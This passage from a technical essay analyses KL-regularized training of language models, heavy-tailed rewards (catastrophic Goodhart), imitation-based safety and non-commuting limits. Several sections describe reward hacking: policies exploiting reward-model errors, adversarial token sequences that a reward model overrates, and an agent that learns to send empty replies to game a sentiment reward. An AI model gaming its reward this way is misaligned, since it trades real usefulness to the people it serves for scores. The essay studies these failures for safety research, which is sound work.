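Even a continuous G can rise steeply from the recovery point. Its slope there is the limit of G(ε)/ε as ε goes to 0. The simple agent from earlier takes the best action with probability v and otherwise copies the base policy. In the four-action example, its expected score is 0.78 + 9.22v, so the slope is 9.22, and halving v halves the change in score. If G(ε) were √ε, the slope would be infinite, and making the change ten times smaller would require a step a hundred times smaller.

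### Normally distributed rewards

For KL-regularized training, the natural measure of the step is the KL divergence D(π‖π₀) from the base policy, and the recovery point is zero divergence. Suppose the base policy's rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The divergence from the optimal policy π* is never negative, so the identity behind that policy gives, for every τ above zero,

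E_π[r] ≤ τ ln Z + τD(π‖π₀)

For normal rewards, τ ln Z equals μ + σ²/(2τ). With a budget of ε nats, the gain in mean reward is therefore at most σ²/(2τ) + τε. This is smallest at τ = σ/√(2ε), which gives

E_π[r] − μ ≤ σ√(2ε)

A policy that shifts the reward distribution upwards without changing its shape reaches this bound. A budget of 0.005 nats allows a gain of 0.1σ, and a budget of 0.00005 nats allows 0.01σ. The gain is continuous at a budget of zero, but its slope there is infinite.

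The infinite slope arises because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance near zero, so a step that is tiny in nats is larger in other units. The previous section's high-temperature formulas combine to give the same square-root pattern, a gain of about √(2Var(r)·D).

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* proves the square-root bound for every sub-Gaussian reward, meaning one whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. The bound depends only on the rewards of the base policy's answers, so no training algorithm can beat it. This partly explains the square-root growth of reward that Korbak and colleagues mentioned but their Bayesian account did not explain, although it doesn't show why training comes close to the bound.

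### Heavy-tailed rewards

A reward is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−ax) for every a above zero. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that continuity fails for such rewards, because a policy can have an arbitrarily high mean reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

The proof constructs the policy. Pick a threshold t, give all rewards above t a total probability of c/t, and leave the relative probabilities on each side of t unchanged. The rewards above t then contribute at least c to the mean, because each of them exceeds t. The divergence is at most about

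(c/t) · ln(1/P(r > t))

where P is the probability under the base policy. For a heavy-tailed reward, the logarithm eventually stays below at for every a above zero, so the divergence goes to zero as t grows. The contribution to the mean stays at c or more, and c can be any number.

A Pareto distribution gives a concrete case. Let the reward exceed t with probability 1/t² for every t from 1 upwards, so that its mean is 2. The average of the rewards above t is then 2t. Raising the chance of exceeding t to 10/t makes those rewards contribute 20 to the mean:

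| Threshold t | Base chance of exceeding t | New chance | New mean reward | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 21.8 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 22.0 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.00001 | 22.0 | 0.00015 |

The mean reward approaches 22 as the divergence shrinks to zero, but it is 2 at zero divergence, so this is a singular limit. With a normally distributed reward, a divergence of 0.00015 nats would allow a gain of only 0.017 standard deviations. The change is also hard to notice, because someone who reads 1,000 outputs of the last policy in the table has a 99% chance of seeing none of the extreme ones.

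The problem remains if we replace the budget with a penalty. However large τ is, the policies in the construction can make the objective, expected reward minus τ times KL divergence, as high as we like, so no optimal policy exists. We therefore recover imitation as τ goes to infinity only if the rewards are not heavy-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues also prove the converse, that for light-tailed rewards the gain in mean reward goes to zero with the divergence. The inequality used for normal rewards shows why. With light tails, τ ln Z approaches μ as τ grows, so we can choose τ large enough to bring τ ln Z close to μ, then ε small enough to make τε negligible.

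These theorems concern distributions of rewards, but they also apply to language models. A model builds its answer one token at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so the model's choices of tokens can produce any distribution over texts. Multiplying each text's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward makes the divergence between the original and reweighted models equal to that between their reward distributions.

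### What happens to the true value

If the score is the sum of a light-tailed true value and a heavy-tailed error, the mean score can grow without limit as the divergence goes to zero, while any gain in the mean true value shrinks to zero. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

"Catastrophic" is a strong word for a model that ends up about as useful as the one it started from. For something worse to happen this close to the base policy, the harm itself has to be heavy-tailed. The theorem then applies directly to the harm, and a policy within a tiny fraction of a nat of the base policy can have enormous expected harm. (A quantilizer can't, because its expected cost is at most 1/q times the base policy's.)

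The proof also covers only some of the policies that score well. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed penalty would more likely send both the reward and the divergence to infinity, which could raise the true value too. They expect more trouble when engineers cap the divergence or keep it near a target by adjusting the penalty. In their toy model, an AI can change the quality of its answers, how often it exploits errors in the score, and how extreme those exploits are. Once the mean score is large, the AI gains more by giving up some quality to make the exploits more extreme than by making them rarer.

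Strictly speaking, no language model has a heavy-tailed reward. A model with a limited context window can produce only finitely many texts, so its rewards are bounded and the gain is always continuous at zero. But the bound may be too high to help. If an engineer clips the Pareto reward at a million, a policy whose reward exceeds 100,000 with probability 0.0001 still has a mean reward of 21, at a KL divergence of 0.0013 nats. A lower cap would work better but can distort the goal. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards gets no extra reward for gains beyond the cap and no extra penalty for losses beyond it.

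### Light tails and independence

The theorems about mean reward hold however the error and the true value are related, but the paper's most encouraging result needs stronger assumptions. If the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then the true value of the optimal policy grows without limit as the penalty weight goes to zero.

Kwa and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong without independence. The true value V is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so it is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of V. Very high scores then come almost entirely from large errors, which occur only when V is at most 1. Selecting ever higher scores therefore never brings the average true value above about 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1,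 because among those cases a higher V makes a high score more likely. The point about independence stands.)

Dependence between the true value and the error can also make selection harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which the true value averages 1 and large errors tend to occur where it is low. If the error has the same 1/t² tail as the Pareto reward, selecting outcomes that score above 20 lowers the average true value to about 0.0025. But when the true value and the error are jointly normal and the true value varies more than the error, selection raises the average true value even if the two are correlated.

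Earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues found that optimizing a learned reward too far lowers the true reward, yet open reward models appear to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence explains this. Light tails limit how much a small step can change the mean, but they don't guarantee that a larger step is an improvement.

### Measuring the tails

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 short texts from Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal. A smaller reward model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens also looked approximately normal, while Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for texts with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would raise the mean reward by only about 0.02 but add more than 13 nats of KL divergence, because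 Llama was so unlikely to write it. Exploiting a reward model this way overcomes a KL penalty only if the reward is large enough to offset the text's improbability.

Newer measurements agree for ordinary text. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) drew 5,000 continuations of a partial solution to a competition mathematics problem. The continuations' scores from Skywork-Reward-V2 were irregularly distributed in the body, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve.

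Samples of this size can't settle whether a tail is heavy, though. Statisticians often summarize a tail by a shape parameter ξ, which is 0 for an exponential tail and 1/k for a tail that falls as 1/t^k. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives the standard error of an estimate of ξ as about (1 + ξ)/√n, where n counts only the observations beyond a high threshold. The top 1% of 16,000 scores is 160 observations, so the standard error is about 0.08 when ξ is 0. An estimate of 0 could easily come from a heavy tail that falls as 1/t¹⁰, where ξ is 0.1. Some heavy-tailed distributions, such as the lognormal, even have a true ξ of 0.

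Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, produced heavier tails by attacking a reward model. They trained a model to find token sequences that Skywork-Reward-V2 overrates. They fed the reward model raw tokens, which did not have to form sensible text. Under a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavy upper tail. This shows that the reward model has serious errors, but the heavy tail appears under the attacking policy, while the theorems concern the base policy.

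### Other divergences

Measuring the step by the chi-squared divergence χ² instead of the KL divergence can restore continuity. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the gain in mean reward to σ√χ², where σ is the reward's standard deviation under the base policy. When the Pareto reward is clipped at a million, σ is about 5, so a chi-squared limit of 0.0013 allows a gain of at most 0.18. A KL limit of the same size allows a gain of 19. A small chi-squared divergence always means a small KL divergence, but *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) points out that the KL divergence can be small when the chi-squared divergence is not.

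Chi-squared divergence is a function of the Rényi divergence of order 2, which is 4.6 nats for every policy in the Pareto table, however small the KL divergence. Without clipping, order 2 is not enough to restore continuity because this reward has infinite variance, but any higher order is enough. In general, order α restores continuity if the reward's absolute value, raised to the power α/(α − 1), has a finite average.

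Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the gain for Rényi divergences of every order above 1. The bound covers some heavy tails but not power laws such as the Pareto distribution. It doesn't shrink to zero as the divergence does, so it rules out unlimited gains but doesn't establish continuity.

They tested the idea by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a small reward model's scores, which they raised to powers of up to 10 (keeping the sign) to fatten the tails. A stronger reward model served as the judge. With a KL penalty, the judge's score rose and then collapsed as training continued to raise the altered reward. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it usually rose and levelled off. The token attack gave a similar contrast. However, all these runs used the same penalty weight. Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so the higher orders penalized the same change at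 least as heavily as KL did, and some of the improvement may come from the stronger penalty.

Chi-squared penalties also often beat KL penalties in the five environments of *Correlated Proxies*. Another approach is to correct the reward score rather than change the divergence. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model so that it no longer overrates unfamiliar answers. Training with the original reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but training with the pessimistic model did better without the penalty.

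### Does current training still use the KL penalty?

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the KL penalty as the core method of regularization, but developers who train reasoning models with rewards from automatic checks often drop it. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes removing it as common practice and reports that doing so did not lead to over-optimization. *MiMo* (2025) also removed it, to give the model more freedom, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026) removed it because the second copy of the model that the penalty requires would not fit in memory.

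Such training gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The check can still be wrong, but its errors can't be very large because the reward is bounded, so heavy tails are not a reason to keep the penalty.

Developers who keep the penalty often give it very little weight. *Euston* (2026), which trains a model not to go along with false mathematical claims, uses 0.001. If we ignore how the algorithm rescales rewards, the optimal policy at τ = 0.001 multiplies the base policy's odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by e¹⁰⁰⁰. This is the maximizing end of the range, where continuity at the imitation end guarantees nothing. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), a penalty of the same weight did not stop a run's reward from crashing to zero after about 900 steps. The paper tested no other weight in that setting and acknowledges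 that a stronger penalty might have helped.

Some developers also move the recovery point during training. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses a weight of 0.02 but replaces the reference model with the current model every 192 steps. Small divergences from successive references can produce a large divergence from the original model. If the reward is normally distributed and its mean rises by 0.1σ between resets, each move is a divergence of 0.005 nats. After ten moves, the model is 0.5 nats from where it started, ten times the sum of the separate divergences.

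### When the base policy is itself an imitation

So far the base policy has stood for behaviour that people trust. In practice it is usually a model that has learned to predict such behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a policy can stay close to this model and still depart from the behaviour people trust.

Let h be the policy of the trusted people. Training an imitator π₀ on their behaviour makes D(h‖π₀) small, and the penalty keeps D(π‖π₀) small, but neither limits D(π‖h). Suppose people never take some disastrous action and the imitator gives it a probability of 0.5%. Then D(h‖π₀) is only 0.005 nats, but D(π₀‖h) is infinite even before any optimization. An optimizer can raise the action's probability to 50% while keeping D(π‖π₀) below 2 nats.

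More data would reduce the 0.5% in familiar situations, but Cohen and colleagues prove that it needn't help in new ones. Their imitator is an idealized Bayesian that, like AIXI, considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. For any event E that has never happened, such as the arrival of a new kind of message, every program that describes how people behave has a counterpart that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues maximum reward. The counterpart is Δ bits longer, where Δ is small if the event and the reward are simple to describe. The two programs have made the same predictions so far, so past data can't change their relative weights. After E, the imitator must therefore give reward-seeking behaviour a weight of roughly 2^(−Δ).

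An optimizer can switch to that behaviour by adding about Δ ln 2 nats of divergence from imitation, and continuing it adds almost nothing. If Δ is 50, the total over the rest of the agent's life is about 35 nats. Spread over a million actions, this is 0.000035 nats per action, which looks like a very small step away from imitation. More data helps only when simple events that had never happened occur, and the complexity of the simplest event that still hasn't happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

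The experiment in the same paper used Mixtral-8x7B, a language model released in 2023, as the imitator. The agent played a teacher in a chat of 256 tokens and earned reward when the student's replies, written by Mixtral, sounded positive. The agent's design capped its total divergence from Mixtral at either 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and the sentiment model reliably scored its empty replies as neutral, at 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, since a model is more likely to produce an empty reply after several others. With 10 nats, the agent sent empty replies less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent's in 89%.

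A divergence of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that the base model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence even that often, so they infer that the agent diverged more from real teachers than from the base model. This is plausible, but nobody measured how real teachers behave. The experiment shows an optimizer exploiting a language model's tendency to continue a simple pattern. As the researchers acknowledge, it does not test the claim that the highest-reward policies are simple in general, and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian.

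One proposal is a more cautious imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about how the people act and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any hypothesis. If an action has a probability of 20% under one hypothesis and zero under another, the imitator gives it zero. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people have of taking it. D(π‖h) therefore can't exceed the agent's divergence from the imitator, so any limit on that divergence also applies to D(π‖h). Requests for help become rarer over time, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of this imitator.

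## When does the order in which limits are taken change the result?

For the Pareto reward from the previous section, with any fixed cap, the largest possible gain in mean reward goes to zero as the KL budget goes to zero. With no cap, every budget above zero allows an unlimited gain. The results differ because the first comes from shrinking the budget before raising the cap, and the second from raising the cap first.

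### Two limits and a scale

Two limits are non-commuting if their joint result depends on which one we take first, or on how fast we take each. For example, let f(n, ε) = 1/(1 + nε). Then:

- n → ∞ first, then ε → 0, gives 0
- ε → 0 first, then n → ∞, gives 1

If n grows and ε shrinks with nε fixed at c, the result is 1/(1 + c), which can take any value between 0 and 1. The function depends only on the product nε, and it changes from near 1 to near 0 around nε = 1. With n = 1,000, it is about 0.99 when ε = 0.00001 and about 0.01 when ε = 0.1, so knowing that n is large isn't enough to choose between the two limits.

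A limit is singular when the behaviour at the limit differs from the limit of the behaviour leading up to it. Robert Batterman, a philosopher of physics, contrasts singular limits with regular ones in an older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, using two quadratic equations. The limit as ε goes to zero is regular for x² + x − 9ε = 0, whose solutions are 0.083 and −1.083 when ε is 0.01 and move smoothly to 0 and −1. The limit is singular for εx² + x − 9 = 0, whose solutions are 8.31 and −108 when ε is 0.01, and 8.99 and −10,009 when ε is 0.0001. At ε = 0 this equation has only one solution, 9, because the other diverges to minus infinity as ε shrinks.

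### Does a singular limit block reduction?

Batterman holds that one physical theory reduces to another only if the limit connecting them is regular. His *Theories between theories* (1995) accepts the reduction of special relativity to Newtonian mechanics, where the corrections shrink smoothly with v/c. It rejects two other standard examples: the reduction of wave optics to ray optics as the wavelength goes to zero, and the reduction of quantum to classical mechanics as Planck's constant goes to zero.

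In a rainbow, raindrops focus sunlight onto surfaces called caustics, where ray optics predicts infinite brightness but wave optics predicts a finite brightness for every wavelength above zero. Batterman argues that explaining a rainbow takes elements of both theories, and that a third theory describes the domain between the two. He acknowledges in an encyclopedia entry that this is not the received view among philosophers of science.

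Boiling is the most disputed case. In thermodynamics, a liquid's density jumps when it boils. Statistical mechanics calculates the same quantities from the molecules, and for any finite number of molecules it generally gives smooth curves, however steep. The jump appears only when the number of molecules is infinite, yet real liquids boil with a finite number.

Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, replies that the puzzle comes from looking at the wrong quantity. He defines a function g_N(x) that is −1 for x below −1/N, +1 for x above 1/N, and the straight line Nx in between. Every g_N is continuous, but as N goes to infinity the functions approach a step that jumps at zero. This sudden loss of continuity looks mysterious until we compare the functions' values. With N = 1,000, g_N differs from the step only where x is within 0.001 of zero.

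The magnetization of a cold magnet behaves much like g_N as an external field passes through zero. The step therefore describes a large magnet conveniently and accurately, even though the magnetization of a real magnet never jumps. Butterfield concludes that the infinite system is not physically real, and that the real behaviour already appears, in a weaker form, before the limit.

The step function also shows how what appears to be one singular limit can involve two limits that do not commute. g_N tends to 0 if x goes to zero from above before N goes to infinity, and to 1 if N goes to infinity first. As Butterfield notes, the convergence is pointwise but not uniform. For every N, the step function is a poor approximation to g_N at some x close to zero.

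Near some phase transitions, the distance over which molecules influence one another grows very large. While that distance is small compared with the size of a finite sample, measurements look as they would for an infinite system. Once it is comparable with the sample's size, peaks that seemed infinite turn out to be tall but finite. Physicists can observe this change, which they call a cross-over.

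The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists many philosophers who answer Batterman as Butterfield does, and some who defend Batterman. In *Emergence and singular limits*, Andrew Wayne (2012) argues that a singular limit does not by itself show that an explanation has failed. In Wayne's example, the van der Pol oscillator, the basic equations can fully explain the large-scale behaviour even though a singular limit is present.

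Butterfield's answer is more useful to someone who has to run a system, because every agent has a temperature above zero and every dataset is finite. However, it does not show that the limit describes a given agent well. Experiments confirm that the infinite model describes kettles, but nobody has comparable measurements for most theoretical models of agents, so the error before the limit has to be calculated.

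### Lowering the temperature with continuous actions

With finitely many actions, the KL-regularized optimum approaches the maximizer as τ goes to zero. In *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) prove that the optimal values also converge when an agent chooses from a continuous range, such as the angle of a steering wheel. However, they converge to the best value achievable with actions the base policy can sample, which may be worse than the true optimum.

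For a single choice, the highest value of the regularized objective is

τ ln ∫ e^(r(a)/τ) dπ₀(a)

As τ goes to zero, this rises to the essential supremum of the reward, which is the lowest number that the base policy's reward has no chance of exceeding. Any set of actions to which the base policy gives probability zero has no effect on the integral, however high their reward.

Suppose an action is any number from 0 to 1, and the base policy picks uniformly. The reward is 1 at exactly ½ and 0 everywhere else, so the true optimum is 1. But the base policy picks ½ with probability 0, so the integral equals 1 and the regularized value is 0 at every temperature τ. The limit as τ → 0 is therefore 0.

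Widening the target slightly reveals the second limit. Let the reward be 1 on an interval of width w. The optimal policy's expected reward is then

we^(1/τ) / (1 − w + we^(1/τ))

| Temperature τ | w = 0.001 | w = 0.000001 | Single point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

For any fixed width w, the reward approaches 1 as the temperature τ goes to 0, but if the width goes to 0 first, the reward approaches 0. If w shrinks as e^(−1/τ), the reward approaches ½. The transition between low and high reward occurs around τ = 1/ln(1/w), which is 0.14 for the wider interval and 0.07 for the narrower one.

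The change is also abrupt. For w = 0.000001, halving the temperature τ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the chance of hitting the interval from 2% to 99.8%. If the interval contained a reward exploit instead of a good action, tests at τ = 0.1 would give little warning of the behavior at τ = 0.05.

Jhaveri and colleagues treat the essential supremum as the best target a practical method can reach. A neural network that draws its actions from a continuous distribution also has zero probability of choosing any single action. The two optima agree if there are finitely many actions and the base policy gives each a positive probability, or if nearby actions have nearly equal long-run values and the base policy covers the whole range of actions.

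### One temperature for estimating, another for acting

The policy may not converge even when the values do. When an agent makes a sequence of choices, each action's long-run value replaces its reward in the formula for the optimal policy, and that value includes expected future KL penalties. Those penalties are proportional to τ, so they vanish from the values as τ goes to zero. But the formula divides the values by τ, which cancels this factor, so the penalties still affect the policy in the limit.

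An agent first goes left or right. If it goes left, it earns 1 at every later step whatever it does. If it goes right, one of the two actions available at each later step earns 1 and the other earns nothing. The maximum total reward is therefore the same in both directions. The base policy picks each action with probability one half, and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step.

After going left, an agent can copy the base policy and incur no further penalty, but after going right it must keep choosing the better of two actions, which adds a penalty of τ ln 2 per step. With discounting, the remaining steps count as 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 9 steps, so the total penalty for going right is about 9τ ln 2. Dividing by τ leaves 9 ln 2 at every low temperature, so the agent goes left with odds of 2⁹, or 512 to 1, even as τ goes to zero.

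Jhaveri and colleagues remove this effect with two temperatures. They estimate the values at a temperature σ and use those values to act at τ. In the example, going right then costs 9σ ln 2, and the odds of going left are about 2^(9σ/τ) to 1. The result depends on how fast σ shrinks compared with τ:

| Estimating temperature σ | Chance of going left at τ = 0.1 | at τ = 0.01 | Limit as τ → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
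| τ² | 65% | 52% | 50% |
| τ | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| √τ | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 100% |

If σ goes to zero faster than τ, the limit is the base policy restricted to the best actions in each state, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Jhaveri and colleagues prove this in general, provided that the base policy gives the best actions at least some fixed positive probability in every state and at every temperature. This condition is easy to meet with finitely many actions but hard to guarantee with continuous ones. They give no convergence rate and acknowledge that nobody can tell in advance how low the temperatures must be.

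The difference appears in an environment with three states and two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, a uniform base policy and σ = τ². In one state, both actions are optimal. As the temperature fell, the ordinary policy came to choose only one of them, while the policy with two temperatures kept choosing both equally often.

An ordinary limit exists in that environment. Jhaveri and colleagues prove that a single temperature leads to a unique limiting policy if the numbers of states and actions are finite, rewards are bounded, and at least one optimal policy has a finite KL divergence from the base policy. The limit is the optimal policy with the smallest total divergence over the agent's future. In the left-or-right example, that total is 0.69 nats, compared with 3.12 nats for going left half the time. The ordinary limit is therefore the better choice for an engineer who relies on total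 KL divergence to keep an agent near trusted behaviour, while the version with two temperatures is better for keeping a variety of good actions available. No theorem yet guarantees that the ordinary policy converges when actions are continuous.

Both limiting policies earn the highest possible average reward, but their risks can differ. In another of the paper's environments, one action guarantees a total of 2, while another gives an even chance of 0 or 4. A designer who cares about bad outcomes as well as averages needs to know which limiting policy the training approaches.

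Numerical precision adds a further limit. Jhaveri and colleagues ran this second environment at temperatures down to 10⁻⁹, using both 64-bit and 32-bit numbers. The ordinary method arrived at a different distribution of rewards at each precision, while the version with two temperatures came close to its intended distribution at both. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, so a value near 1 carries a rounding error of up to about 10⁻⁷. Divided by a temperature of 10⁻⁹, that error can change the odds between two equally good actions by a factor of about e¹⁰⁰. The two-temperature version chose actions at the square root of the temperature used for estimation, about 0.00003, where the same error changes the odds by less than 1%.

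### A nearly singular model

Singular learning theory has a similar pair of limits, in the amount of data and in how close a model is to being singular. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) defines λ for a given model, true distribution and prior. A small change in the true distribution can therefore make λ jump.

*Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) includes a three-parameter model, a mixture of two bell curves, in which the order of limits can change the result. If the truth is a single standard bell curve, the learning coefficient λ is ¾. If the truth is two distinct curves, λ is 3/2, half the number of parameters, however close together the curves are. But a hundred data points are too few to distinguish two nearly identical curves from one.

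A model with two parameters, a and b, allows an exact calculation. Let its expected loss, above the best achievable, be

K = ε(a² + b²) + (a² + b²)²

If ε is above zero, the first term dominates close to the origin, so K is below a small threshold δ where s = a² + b² is below about δ/ε. The area of that region is proportional to δ, so λ = 1, the regular value. If ε is zero, the region is s < √δ, so λ = ½. Levine notes that λ is below d/2 whenever the best parameters form a curve or surface. Here the best parameter is a single point even at ε = 0, and λ falls only because the loss is so flat around it.

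Give a and b a uniform prior on the disc where s is at most 1, and average out the noise in the data, so that only K matters. In polar coordinates the angle integrates away, and the marginal likelihood becomes an integral over s. For n of 100 or more, extending its upper end from 1 to infinity makes no visible difference:

Z = ∫₀^∞ e^(−n(εs + s²)) ds

Completing the square gives εs + s² = (s + ε/2)² − ε²/4, so

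Z = (√π / (2√n)) · e^(x²) · erfc(x), where x = ε√n/2

The complementary error function, erfc(x), is 2/√π times the area under e^(−u²) to the right of x. It equals 1 at x = 0, and for large x the product e^(x²) erfc(x) is close to 1/(x√π). The free energy above the best achievable loss, −ln Z, therefore has two simple forms:

- when x is small, ½ ln n + 0.12
- when x is large, ln n − ln(1/ε)

The slope of −ln Z in ln n acts as an effective learning coefficient at each sample size. Differentiating gives

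λ_eff = ½ − x² + x / (√π · e^(x²) erfc(x))

For ε = 0.01, the results are:

| n | Effective coefficient | Exact −ln Z | Singular form | Regular form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.53 | 2.48 | 2.42 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.58 | 3.74 | 3.57 | 2.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 5.21 | 4.73 | 4.61 |
| 100,000 | 0.89 | 7.05 | 5.88 | 6.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.98 | 9.23 | 7.03 | 9.21 |

The model is regular, and the free energy formula correctly gives it a coefficient of 1 as n goes to infinity. With 100 data points, however, it behaves almost exactly like a singular model. A sample of n points is enough to distinguish parameters from the optimum only where s is above roughly 1/√n, and the quadratic term matters only where s is below about ε. The model therefore behaves like a regular one only once n is well above 1/ε², which is 10,000 for the ε = 0.01 used here. For ε = 10⁻⁶, this would take far more than a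 trillion data points, so for most practical purposes that model's coefficient is ½.

The slope depends on n and ε only through ε√n. If we let n grow first, the slope approaches 1, and if we let ε shrink first, it is ½. If ε shrinks as 1/√n, the slope stays at 0.71.

BIC's error is non-uniform in the same way. Its penalty for two parameters is ln n, so for large n it overstates the exact value by about ln(1/ε). This error is bounded for every fixed ε, as the theory guarantees, and is about 4.6 nats when ε is 0.01. But it grows without limit as ε shrinks, so no single bound holds for every ε.

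The slope of a model's penalty can settle long before its ranking against other models does. Suppose a rival model fits equally well and has a penalty of ¾ ln n. By a million data points, the nearly singular model's penalty is rising faster than the rival's, at 0.98 against 0.75 nats per unit of ln n. But it is still lower, at 9.23 against 10.36 nats, because it rose more slowly earlier. The rival's penalty becomes the lower one only at about n = 1/ε⁴, or 100 million.

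The slope of −ln Z equals n times the posterior average of K, so the estimator λ̂ that researchers use on trained networks measures the same slope, but at nβ instead of n. For a million data points and β = 1/ln n, nβ is only about 72,000. Without the estimator's added pull towards the trained parameters, λ̂ for this model would be 0.87, compared with a slope of 0.98 at the full sample size and a limit of 1. Researchers should therefore report nβ with any estimate of λ.

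### Reporting the order and the scale

A claim of recovery that involves two limits should state which one is taken first and at what scale the result changes. "A regular model recovers BIC's penalty" is true for each fixed ε as n grows, but a user of the model above also needs to know that the result changes around n = 1/ε². Claims about Hodges' estimator should also state the scale, because the estimator becomes safe only when n is well above 1/θ⁴.

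For KL-regularized training with finitely many answers, the claim that low temperatures recover maximization assumes that the best answer has a fixed base probability p. If that answer leads all the others by Δ, the policy starts to favour it when τ falls to about Δ/ln(1/p). For the earlier 100-token answer, with its base probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹ and a lead of 1, this threshold is about τ = 0.014, and it falls as the answers get longer. If the answers keep getting longer while the temperature stays fixed, the policy ends up rarely giving the best answer.

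Users often don't know the quantity that sets the scale, such as ε or the base probability of an exploit. Measuring the effective coefficient at several sample sizes, or the policy at several temperatures, can reveal a change under way, but steady measurements don't rule out a later change. With ε = 0.0001, for example, the model's effective coefficient is 0.50 at ten thousand data points and 0.53 at a million, and it approaches 1 only well beyond a hundred million.

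## How much should a successful recovery raise confidence in a framework?

A recovery can come with a rate, an order of limits and a scale, and still be weak evidence for the framework that yields it. Call a framework sound if its claims hold in the new cases it is meant for, such as agents under Knightian uncertainty or networks with redundant parameters. By Bayes' rule, learning of a recovery multiplies the odds that the framework is sound by the likelihood ratio

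P(recovery | sound) / P(recovery | unsound)

Nobody has measured these probabilities for alignment frameworks, so the numbers below are only illustrative. They are based on the assumptions that 99% of sound frameworks would yield the old result, and that the framework had a 20% chance of being sound before anyone checked whether it yields that result.

| Unsound frameworks that also yield the result | Odds multiplier after success | New chance of being sound | Odds multiplier after failure | New chance of being sound |
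|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 22% | 0.1 | 2.4% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 33% | 0.02 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 9.9 | 71% | 0.011 | 0.3% |

In the first row, success adds about two percentage points of confidence in the framework, and failure nearly rules it out. Easy checks are therefore worth running early, even though passing them is only weak evidence for the framework. Aryal and colleagues called their recovery of Bayes' rule a "sanity check", a label that suits a test of this kind.

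Ten independent recoveries that each multiply the odds by 1.1 would together multiply them by 2.6. But recoveries are often not independent. For example, once an infra-Bayesian agent with one distribution acts as a Bayesian does, every theorem about how Bayesians act applies to that agent automatically.

The failure columns apply only when someone has shown that the framework can't yield the old result. A missing proof is much weaker evidence. Kosoy's first regret bound for imprecise bandits was a factor of D worse than the classical one, but the gap turned out to come from the algorithm and its proof. Similarly, Uranus's orbit seemed to contradict Newton's theory until astronomers found Neptune.

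### A likelihood ratio from astronomy

Both halves of the ratio can be quantified in a case from physics. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts a little each century, and Newtonian theory left about 43 arcseconds of that shift unexplained. *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* (Jefferys and Berger, 1992) compares two explanations. General relativity predicts 42.9 arcseconds, with nothing to adjust. The other explanation is a "fudged" Newtonian theory with an adjustable quantity, such as the exponent in the law of gravity, which could differ slightly from 2.

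The observed value published in 1921 was 41.6, with a standard deviation of about 2. Jefferys and Berger model the fudged theory's predictions as a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 50, because a much larger effect would have shown up in the orbits of other planets. The probability density at 41.6 is 0.16 under Einstein's theory and 0.0056 under the fudged one, a ratio of 28.6. The choice of 50 hardly matters, since no normal distribution centred on zero gives a ratio below 27.8.

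The fudged theory could fit the observation perfectly well, but the observation supports it less than its rival because it could have fitted 10 or −60 just as easily. A framework with many free choices might similarly have yielded results other than the old one it recovers, but nobody has an equivalent of the planetary data to show how widely those results might have varied. The denominator of the ratio therefore remains a matter of judgement for alignment frameworks.

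### Egan's law

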